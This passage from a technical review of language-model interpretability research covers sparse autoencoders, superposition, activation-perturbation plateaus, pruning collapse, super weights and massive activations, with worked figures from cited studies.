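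Absorption is harder to defend, because it can create overlap that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", with directions at right angles. Both are active on every "lion". An SAE can lower its penalty by pointing its lion direction halfway between the two and leaving its L feature inactive on that word, for the same reason that it would merge French and dog. Its L feature then has unexplained gaps, and its lion direction has an overlap of 0.71 with the L direction. Theoretical work by Tang and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, traces such failures to the training objective, although it doesn't imply that every SAE must have them.

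One behaviour can correspond to very different numbers of features. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. Prakash and colleagues, however, had to remove 2,538 SAE features to control refusal in a version of Gemma-2-2B, partly because backup features became active when others were suppressed (cited in Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral Superposition*).

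### Disagreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different directions. If SAEs identified the model's features, both would learn the same directions. Korznikov and colleagues observed one possible cause. In one of their SAEs, the variance explained had nearly levelled off after 5% of training, while most directions were still close to their random starting points.

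Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. If a model has a million features and each dictionary has room for a tenth of them, both could contain only real features and still share few. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for about 40% of the London boroughs, so incomplete dictionaries are common. But incompleteness doesn't explain why two runs would disagree about features that occur often, which any dictionary should include.

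Agreement between runs would be much stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because random directions can't produce it. For any given direction in the Gemma layer, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. A feature that reappears in every run with a similarity near 1 must come from the activations. It could still be a merged feature, since the same sparsity penalty encourages merging in every run.

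### The unexplained remainder

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, a remainder that some researchers call dark matter. It was up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet and is about 15% for the trained dictionary in the table above. The remainder may consist of many rare features that the dictionary missed, as happened with the artificial data. If so, the dictionary understates how many features the model stores. Some of the remainder may instead not be a sum of a few directions, in which case a larger dictionary would only approximate it with more and more pieces. The size of the remainder doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

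### Circles and curves

Some properties take more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months, and Gurnee and colleagues found quantities that vary along curved paths. Ivanov and colleagues mention that Evo 2, a model of DNA, arranges species on a curved surface according to their evolutionary relationships.

When a model represents a concept as a circle, an SAE's features can overlap in a way that looks like superposition. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so their unit vectors have an inner product of 0.62. A dictionary with one direction per day therefore has seven overlapping directions in two dimensions. But two features at right angles, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, can describe the same circle without overlap.

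The better description depends on how later layers read the plane. If they use the two coordinates to work out "three days after Friday" by rotation, two features are enough. If they read each day separately, with a threshold between 0.62 and 1, the plane holds seven recoverable features with overlapping directions, which meets the definition of superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* showed with its circle of months that the shape alone can't determine which description is better.

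Curves create the same problem for counting directions. Suppose a model represents the length of a line of text as a position along a curve. An SAE can cover the curve with ten directions, each active for a range of lengths, or with fifty, each active for a narrower range. Neighbouring directions overlap either way, and the number of directions depends on the dictionary.

These findings are consistent with superposition, because the additive model can include features with several dimensions. Each term fᵢwᵢ becomes Vᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is a short list of rᵢ numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix with rᵢ columns. A circular feature has rᵢ = 2. If the sum of the rᵢ exceeds m, features must share dimensions.

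A thousand circles need only 2,000 dimensions, so they would all fit at right angles to each other in a layer of width 4,096. But a dictionary with seven points on each circle would have 7,000 directions, which would wrongly suggest that different circles have to overlap. With 3,000 circles, which need 6,000 dimensions, different circles would have to overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that circles and curves limit how widely the picture of one direction per feature applies, and that nobody yet knows how common they are.

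### Overlap from packing and overlap from structure

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for overlap. Incidental interference arises when unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions to save space. Structural interference arises when features share dimensions because their relationships matter, as with the days of the week. Only incidental interference suggests that the layer has too few dimensions for its features. The list of directions an SAE returns doesn't show which kind of interference is present.

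Their method for finding groups of related directions starts with the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The table of inner products between features, WᵀW, changes when someone lists the features in a different order, but F doesn't. Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Adding up the contributions of all five gives

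F = diag(3/2, 3/2, 2).

The eigenvalue 3/2 belongs to the plane, with three features in two dimensions, and the eigenvalue 2 belongs to the axis, with two features in one dimension. Their reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities that Elhage and colleagues calculated for triangles and opposite pairs. Ivanov and colleagues then measure the fraction of each feature's squared length that lies in each eigenvalue's space. Rock lies entirely in the plane and heads lies entirely on the axis, so the two features can't interfere. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature ends up in a single eigenvalue's space once the features have used all the available capacity.

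The method describes whole groups of features instead of pairs, and it can be applied to any weight matrix. It is limited as a test for superposition in language models. Two separate triangles in different planes have the same eigenvalue, so eigenvalues alone can't distinguish them. In the running example, with 65,536 random directions, no eigenvalue stands out and there are no groups to find. If W comes from an SAE, any directions the SAE has split or merged remain so in the analysis. The proofs concern toy networks, where W is known.

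### Overlap in the output layer

The directions in a language model's output layer, or language model head, are known, so no dictionary is needed to find them. The layer has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of this vector with the final activation gives the token's score as the next token. Vocabularies often contain more than 50,000 tokens, while the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions, so many of them must overlap.

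Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used these vectors to test whether superposition explains why wider models have lower loss. They began with a version of the ReLU autoencoder in which some features are more common than others. By adjusting weight decay, they could control how many features the network stored, and they found two regimes:

- **Weak superposition.** The network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest, so the loss comes from dropped features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1).
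- **Strong superposition.** The network stores every feature, so the loss comes from interference. Squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they rescaled the token vectors to length 1, the mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m. To compare losses, they fitted

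loss = C/m^a + a constant,

where the constant covers the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted value of 1. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of the first term instead of 50%. For the Chinchilla models, earlier work on how loss depends on model size implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The exponents fit strong superposition much better than weak superposition. Token frequencies in text follow a power law with α close to 1, so weak superposition would predict an exponent near 0. But Liu and colleagues mention other theories that also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, an exponent of 1, though mainly for networks with more capacity than their data require. Wider models are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls in a similar way.

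The mean squared overlap of 1/m shows that the token vectors are spread out widely rather than crowded into a few directions, but it doesn't show that training arranged them in any special way. Random vectors have the same mean squared overlap, and the argument behind the Welch bound shows that no arrangement of so many vectors could have a much lower one.

We can infer little about the middle layers from these results. The token vectors are readout vectors, and two features' readout vectors can overlap without causing confusion if the activations are arranged suitably. The toy model has no transformer layers and treats each token as one indivisible feature. A middle layer has to represent whatever helps predict the next token, such as a grammatical role or the topic of a paragraph, and it doesn't need a separate direction for every word in the vocabulary. Shi and colleagues accept that the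 measurements support one interpretation of the output layer, but not that they explain how loss depends on width throughout the network. They suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change. Running that test in a middle layer would first require a reliable list of features.

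## Perturbing activations inside language models

Perturbation experiments offer another way to test whether a language model's features overlap, which an SAE's directions can't settle. They don't need a complete list of features. Researchers change one activation by a controlled amount and measure how much the output changes. If later layers correct small errors, as computing with overlapping features seems to require, the output should barely change for small perturbations, then change quickly as they get larger.

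### The basic experiment

The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token position.
2. Run the model on the same text again, but replace h with a changed vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the result with that of the first run.

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed activations in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of width 768. They used ten-token passages of web text and changed only the last token's vector, near the start of the model, so that the change could affect almost all the layers.

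One measure of the effect is the distance between the two runs' activations in a late layer. Another is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are identical. For example, if the probabilities of two possible tokens change from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.37.

The choice of measure affects how flat a curve looks. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a perturbation one tenth the size produces about a hundredth of the divergence, even in a linear network. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the activation at the very end of the model, where no layers remained to correct the change. When they measured distance instead, the first part of the curve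 was a sloping straight line. An activation plateau is therefore a range in which the model is much less sensitive than usual but still responds to changes.

### Norm, covariance and direction

A perturbation can also change the length (norm) of an activation. Transformers usually rescale the vector before a module reads it, so a change in length can hide or exaggerate the effect of a change in direction. To avoid this, researchers often rotate the activation by an angle θ towards a unit vector u at right angles to it:

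h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u.

Rotating an activation doesn't change its length. At 40 degrees, the component along the original direction is 77% as long as the original activation, and the new perpendicular component is 64% as long. Adding perpendicular noise 0.84 times as long as the activation and then rescaling the sum to the original length would have the same effect.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A uniformly random direction lies mostly along directions where activations hardly vary, and Heimersheim and Mendel found GPT-2 much less sensitive to perturbations in such random directions. They therefore drew most of their random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

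Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's output much more than a change of the same length in a uniformly random direction. This suggested that SAEs made unusually harmful errors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions and found that the two effects were generally similar, though the match varied from layer to layer. The use of uniformly random directions had made the original result look more puzzling than it was.

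A step from the original activation h towards another activation t adds a multiple of t − h, which strengthens the features of t but also has the unintended effect of weakening all the features of h. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −h changed the output more than directions without it. To avoid this, they used the difference between two activations other than h.

### Real activations and random starting points

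Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations in random directions and found that the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the same kind of perturbation changed the output immediately.

The difference between starting from real activations and starting from random vectors with the same mean and covariance is more informative than the 40 degrees. In the running example, with 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation of 40 degrees would push only about one active feature below a threshold of 0.5, so tolerating it doesn't require any correction over several layers. The KL divergence also flattens the start of every curve. Neither effect explains why the layers respond differently to the two starting points.

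A commenter on the post argued that a model that behaves correctly and represents features linearly would produce results like these even without superposition. Heimersheim replied that the results still need some explanation in terms of error correction, though not necessarily the one based on superposition.

The evidence about sensitive directions is weaker. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that perturbations towards other real activations left the plateau at shorter lengths than perturbations towards random ones. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The output changed fastest at an average perturbation length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones, compared with a typical activation length of 56.

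Both experiments used directions with a −h component. When Lee and Heimersheim removed this component, real and covariance-matched random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

−h can't be the whole explanation, because both the real and the random directions contained it, and a rotation removes it. But the near-tie is a problem for the theory, which predicts that moving along differences between real activations leaves the plateau sooner than moving in random directions.

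Lee and Heimersheim found that individual SAE directions all affected the output more than uniformly random directions did. Some had a larger effect than covariance-matched directions and some a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it allowed to be active.

### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one real activation to another in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One example used the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". Along the line, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. The researchers call the areas on either side of the jump stable regions.

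The output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate as its activations were moved from those for a prompt ending in "a cloud of mist" to those for one ending in "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region. If the model corrected each feature separately, it seems the output should jump here too, because the feature for mist has to switch off and the one for dust has to switch on. Larger Qwen2 models showed less contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts, possibly because they make more precise predictions.

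To measure the effect of training and size, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps were steeper later in training and in larger models, so plateaus are learned and not just a consequence of architecture. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

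Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, studied where in a model the jumps arise. They moved between the activations of two prompts in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and measured the position of each later activation x relative to the two endpoints A and B:

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖).

This value is 0 at A and 1 at B, and it would rise almost in a straight line if the layers were linear. For some pairs of prompts, it did rise that way in the model's output. For others, each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper, much as applying the staircase function repeatedly does. The sharpness depended mostly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, though earlier layers sharpened the boundary somewhat more.

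Shinkle and Heimersheim also held the output of either the attention modules or the MLPs constant while they moved between the prompts. Holding attention constant hardly changed the plateaus, but holding the MLPs constant made them disappear. A version of the model without the usual rescaling step had nearly identical plateaus.

These results are consistent with error correction, which theoretical constructions also implement with nonlinear neurons. But MLPs do much of a transformer's nonlinear processing, so they would probably be involved even if the plateau served a different purpose.

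### Activations built from SAE features

Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that artificial activations made from SAE features would also have plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues tested a version of this prediction by replacing each active SAE feature in a real activation with another, about equally common feature at the same strength.

The resulting activations had less pronounced plateaus than both real activations and covariance-matched random vectors. A second method also tried to preserve each feature's overlap with the strongest feature, but its plateaus were only about as pronounced as those of the random vectors. In a separate test, the SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

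If later layers corrected each feature separately, any sum of a realistic number of features should have a plateau. Either many of the SAE's directions are not the model's own features, or the plateau also depends on which features occur together.

### A test of feature-specific correction

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a perturbation along one feature's direction leaves the plateau sooner than an equally long perturbation that mixes two feature directions. It should if later layers preserve features and suppress interference, and this prediction doesn't depend on the length of the plateau.

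Researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and measured the distance this moved activations in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short passages. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the maximum distance that the less responsive direction could cause.

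The test takes two directions at right angles, u₁ and u₂, with plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂. It then measures the angle α for many mixtures cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, and finds the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p depends only on how mixtures compare with the pure directions. If both directions have the same plateau-breaking angle, an even mixture needs a sideways component 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure direction needs to leave the plateau. This factor is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity. In that limit, a mixture leaves the plateau only when its component along one of the directions reaches that direction's threshold.

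Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature directions and three kinds of controls. The last column gives the extra length that an even mixture would need at the mean exponent.

| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
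| SAE | The most active features of an existing SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | A search for directions with the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random differences | Average difference between randomly paired passages | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | Uniformly random choice | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

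Random differences are the most important control. Like contrastive directions, they are averages of differences between real activations, but the paired passages have no concept in common. Their exponent is clearly lower than that of contrastive directions, so the covariance of real activations doesn't explain the contrastive result. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, because their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of the controls.

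The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Across these models and many changes to the method, including other layers, thresholds and measures of the output, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

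### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With an exponent of 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which can't make all the feature directions more sensitive than all their mixtures. If the form gives every direction the same weight, all directions are equally sensitive. Otherwise, a mixture of heavily weighted features can have more effect than a lightly weighted feature alone.

The running example shows how much the exponent p matters when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose all 65,536 features are equally sensitive and the response depends on the sum of |⟨wᵢ, v⟩|ᵖ over all of them.

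- **p = 2.** A perturbation of length 1 along one feature gives a sum of about 17, made up of 1 for the feature itself and 16 for its small overlaps with all the others. A random direction gives about 16. The random perturbation therefore needs to be only 3% longer to have the same effect.
- **p = 4.** The small overlaps almost vanish when raised to the fourth power. The sums are about 1.01 and 0.012, so a random perturbation has to be about three times as long.
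- **p = 2.42.** A random perturbation has to be about 12% longer.

The measured exponents would therefore give features only a small advantage in a layer like this one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponents are probably higher, because contrastive and SAE directions only approximate the model's features. In their denoising network, the exponent fell from 3–3.4 along the true feature directions to 2.3–2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The lower range is close to the values for language models.

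In the denoising network with eight features per neuron, perturbations along single features left the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, compared with 4.7 for an even mixture and 5.9 for random directions. The network's connections were random, and the researchers adjusted only a few settings, such as the scale of its input and output. The results therefore validate the measurement, but they don't show that training leads to this kind of correction. It is also impossible to check whether contrastive directions in Gemma have a similarity of 0.8 with true features.

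An exponent above 2 also doesn't require overlap. If every feature had its own axis and later layers applied a separate threshold to each, pure directions would still leave the plateau sooner than mixtures. The test on Gemma used 33 contrastive directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The researchers kept only pairs with an overlap below 0.1, then made the directions in each pair exactly orthogonal.

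The result is good evidence that the model treats these directions differently from their mixtures. Correction in superposition also requires the model to do this for more directions than it has dimensions, which nobody has tested. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report from preliminary work that searching for high exponents finds directions that don't otherwise behave like features.

### Other explanations for the plateau

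Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim name two other possible causes of plateaus, learned robustness and a return to a curved surface of normal activations. Learned robustness could explain why plateaus appear during training. But a model equally insensitive in all directions would have an exponent of 2, so uniform robustness doesn't explain why contrastive directions stand out from their mixtures.

Later layers might instead return activations to a surface. If that surface is nearly flat over the distance tested, the layers would remove the part of a perturbation that points away from it and respond to the rest, which again gives an exponent of 2. A strongly curved surface, or one with separate parts, could give a higher exponent, so the experiment doesn't rule out this alternative.

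Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, provide newer evidence that perturbed activations return to normal. They rotated activations through a full circle in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much the next layers lengthened each vector. Real activations lay in a region where vectors grew moderately, and vectors outside it grew much more.

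Covariance-matched random vectors lay in the same region as real activations but behaved differently, and at many layers they became shorter. At the best layer for each model, growth alone was enough to tell the two kinds apart. The real activation grew more than the random vector in 96.5% to 99.7% of pairs, depending on the model. As random vectors passed through further layers, they grew more like real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement towards normal regions, but similar growth is only indirect evidence of that.

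They also found a band of high sensitivity between pairs of real activations, but usually not between pairs of random vectors. They describe the areas on either side of this band as attracting basins, comparable to the stored patterns of a Hopfield network. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin and those from compliant answers into another. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

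Basins are compatible with feature-specific correction, because a threshold on one feature is also a boundary between two basins. The two accounts differ in how many combinations of features are stable. If 20 features each have their own threshold, about a million combinations are stable, including ones that never occur in text. If later layers restore only familiar combinations, an unusual sum of real features would not have a plateau. The weak plateaus around activations built from SAE features favour the view that only familiar combinations are stable, if the SAE's directions are right.

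### Injected vectors fade

Most of these experiments measure a perturbation's effect only after many layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect layer by layer after adding vectors for concepts such as "trumpets" and "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and normal activations returned towards 1, and the component along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

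The cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence of correction, because the residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer. Suppose an injection of length 6 is at right angles to an activation of length 8, so the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed activations is 0.8. If later layers lengthen the original activation to 80 and leave the injection unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.997 without any correction.

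The decay along the injected direction is better evidence. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the component can shrink only if later modules add something that points the opposite way.

Information about the injected vector outlasted the vector itself, evidently because attention had carried it to later tokens. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model identified the sentence with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With injections at layer 11 or later, accuracy was no better than chance. They attribute this to the vector's fading and to the small number of layers left in which the model could use the information.

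It is unclear whether the fading is the kind of correction that superposition needs. That correction should remove interference but preserve features, and a concept vector is presumably close to a feature or a sum of several. Researchers could test this further by injecting random vectors of the same length and checking whether they fade faster. If both kinds of vector faded equally fast, the fading would look more like a general return to normal activations.

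### Flat, then steep

When the activations of two prompts lie in different stable regions, moving from one to the other usually changes the output little at first, then a great deal over a short distance, and then little again. This pattern resembles a network with correction thresholds more than a single linear readout. It differs both from graceful degradation, where performance declines in proportion to the error, and from a collapse at the first small error.

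Averaging can hide this shape. Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations towards a real activation in steps of length 0.5. The steepest point came after 41.1 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 steps. Suppose that each output jumps from its old value to its new one at its steepest point, and that these points are normally distributed. The average over many activations then rises as follows.

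| Perturbation length | Average change, as a share of the full jump |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 30 | 97% |

The average rises from 10% to 90% over a length of about 13, although each output changes all at once. If the jumps were spread evenly between lengths of 0 and 50, the average would rise in a straight line and look like graceful degradation, even though no single output changed gradually.

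Janiak and colleagues partly avoided this problem by finding the steepest slope of each curve before combining the results. Lee and Heimersheim mainly used averages over about 2 million tokens, and they caution that the differences between directions were less clear in the individual curves they examined.

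## Damage to neurons, weights and input tokens

Most damage to a language model is coarser than a controlled change to one activation. Engineers remove neurons or layers to make a model cheaper to run, or store its weights at lower precision, and users type prompts with missing or misspelt words. Performance often declines gently at first. Superposition may be one reason, but the calculation for zeroed coordinates showed that the decline should be gentle whenever features are spread out, whether or not they overlap. Several other things can hide damage, and a few tiny changes ruin a model completely.

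### Where the curves bend

Researchers often measure such damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *PIP* (2025) gives results for a method that removes whole layers from OPT models while trying to keep the critical ones. The last column converts perplexity back into loss.

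| Model | Share removed | Perplexity | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | none | 16.9 | 2.83 |
| OPT-1.3B | 12.5% | 20.4 | 3.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | 20.8% | 38.7 | 3.66 |
| OPT-1.3B | 29.2% | 98.9 | 4.59 |
| OPT-6.7B | none | 13.2 | 2.58 |
| OPT-6.7B | 12.5% | 15.6 | 2.75 |
| OPT-6.7B | 21.9% | 19.8 | 2.98 |
| OPT-6.7B | 31.2% | 35.3 | 3.56 |

Perplexity exaggerates the bend because it grows exponentially even when the loss rises linearly. But the smaller model's loss also bends, rising by about 0.015 per percentage point at first and by about 0.11 in the last step.

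Removing the least important parts first also bends the performance curve. Suppose that ten layers independently contribute 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units to performance. Removing them from least to most important lowers performance by a total of 1, 3, 6 and then 10 units over the first four removals. The loss accelerates even though no layer depends on any other.

The scoring rule can also turn a small loss of accuracy at each step into a large drop in score. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed 5% to 35% of the neurons in models for mathematics and code. Scores fell slowly until about 15–20% of the neurons were removed, then much faster. The models also began to have trouble ending their answers. The mathematics score counted only exact matches. If a solution takes 20 independent steps, lowering the accuracy of each step from 99% to 95% lowers the share of correct solutions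 from 82% to 36%.

Sudden collapse can also depend on which layers are missing. According to *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), a model's preference for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question appears abruptly at a certain depth. Models still chose the correct answer when pruning removed only layers after this point, but collapsed when it removed earlier ones. In Qwen3-4B, the preference appears at layer 30, which leaves only the last 17% of the depth to prune. The later the preference appeared, the less pruning a model tolerated (correlation −0.96).

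The position of the bend can vary widely between image classifiers. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) reports a bend at about 98% of the weights removed for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and about 60% for a vision transformer. The position also depends on the task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. As they removed the smallest weights, accuracy fell much sooner for 7 and 9, which look alike, than for 0 and 7. The number of neurons was the same for both pairs, so the position of the bend doesn't measure how densely a layer packs its features.

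A flat curve doesn't show that the features are intact either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites Duan's study of quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits. Rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the active features in a sparse autoencoder.

### A handful of weights or neurons

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reported that removing a single weight can ruin a model with billions of them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) found that zeroing the weights Yu and colleagues had identified in five models raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, which is as bad as choosing at random among 42,024 tokens. In OLMo-1B, it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy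 on a set of science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, down from 73.3%, probably because it only had to rank four given answers.

A large weight isn't necessarily critical. Subramanian and colleagues picked weights by size alone in five other models, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but a search by size could have missed the critical weights in those models.

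Small groups of neurons can be just as important. In the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found four neurons whose removal raised perplexity by up to four orders of magnitude, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. Masking all four raised perplexity by five to six orders of magnitude, but masking three or fewer did only mild damage.

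Ordinary pruning would rarely reveal that losing four particular neurons would ruin a model. If someone removes 10% of the neurons at random, the chance of removing all four is about 1 in 10,000, and pruning the smallest weights first leaves unusually large ones in place. The model can therefore have a smooth pruning curve despite depending on those four neurons.

### Massive activations

Yu and colleagues found that super weights are the source of massive activations, which Sun and colleagues had described in 2024 as a few coordinates of the residual stream with extremely large values. There are typically fewer than ten, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They occur in the same coordinates whatever the text, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports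 that they emerge abruptly in one layer. Zeroing even the largest few makes a model's performance collapse.

Massive activations do a different job from ordinary features, so this is weaker evidence against spread-out storage than it looks. Part of that job concerns attention. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that tokens with massive activations contribute almost the same vector to every position on every input, so they act as a constant. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit constant in its attention modules, massive activations didn't form.

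Zeroing a massive activation also changes the scale of the other coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations as implicit parameters that act through normalisation, the rescaling step before each module. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has the value 1,000 and the others have a size of 1. Rescaling the vector so that its squared entries average 1 divides every coordinate by about 16. The large coordinate becomes 64 and the others about 0.06, so the module receives nearly the same vector whatever the other coordinates contain. If the large coordinate is zeroed, the others stay at about 1 after rescaling, which is about 16 times too large. By contrast, zeroing one coordinate of an evenly spread feature removes only 1/4,096 of its signal.

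Researchers disagree about whether a transformer needs massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that some alternative forms of normalisation suppress them but leave attention sinks in place, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a change to the value path with the same result. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the residual stream into a scratchpad and a protected channel for the answer. The models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, formed a massive activation again in the protected channel, which Vemula takes as evidence that it is functional. But in the larger model it was only a quarter as prominent as in a standard transformer, and another modification shrank it just as much, with little difference in perplexity. A trained model can depend heavily on massive activations even if a different architecture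 could do without such large ones.

In either case, they are not features in the sense used here, because their values barely depend on the text. Superposition makes no prediction about them, but they do show that not everything a transformer stores is spread over many coordinates.

### Missing and misspelt words

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied damage to the input. They trained small transformers with no MLPs only on clean number sequences, such as 12787, 12757, 12727, and then replaced some of the numbers at test time. When the replacements were zeros, the ten-layer model predicted the next number correctly in 95% of cases with a tenth of the numbers corrupted, 67% with three tenths and 23% with half.

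They also tested five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. They corrupted the text in four ways:

- deleting words
- replacing words with common ones such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling the letters inside words
- inserting irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim."

Accuracy fell steadily as corruption increased. Deletion and replacement did the most damage, and irrelevant sentences did the least. Garg and Beck never corrupted the answer choices, or the answer where it appeared in a passage. With half its words deleted, one question about rubbing hands together read "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", and the choices still included dry palms and palms covered with oil.

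Recovery here comes from redundancy across tokens. In a sequence with a constant step, two neighbouring intact numbers are enough to work out the step, and Garg and Beck always left the last number intact. Even if half of 40 numbers are wrong, about nine or ten pairs of intact neighbours remain. Superposition doesn't supply this information. If a word is missing from the input, its features never enter the activation at that position, regardless of how the layer would have stored them.

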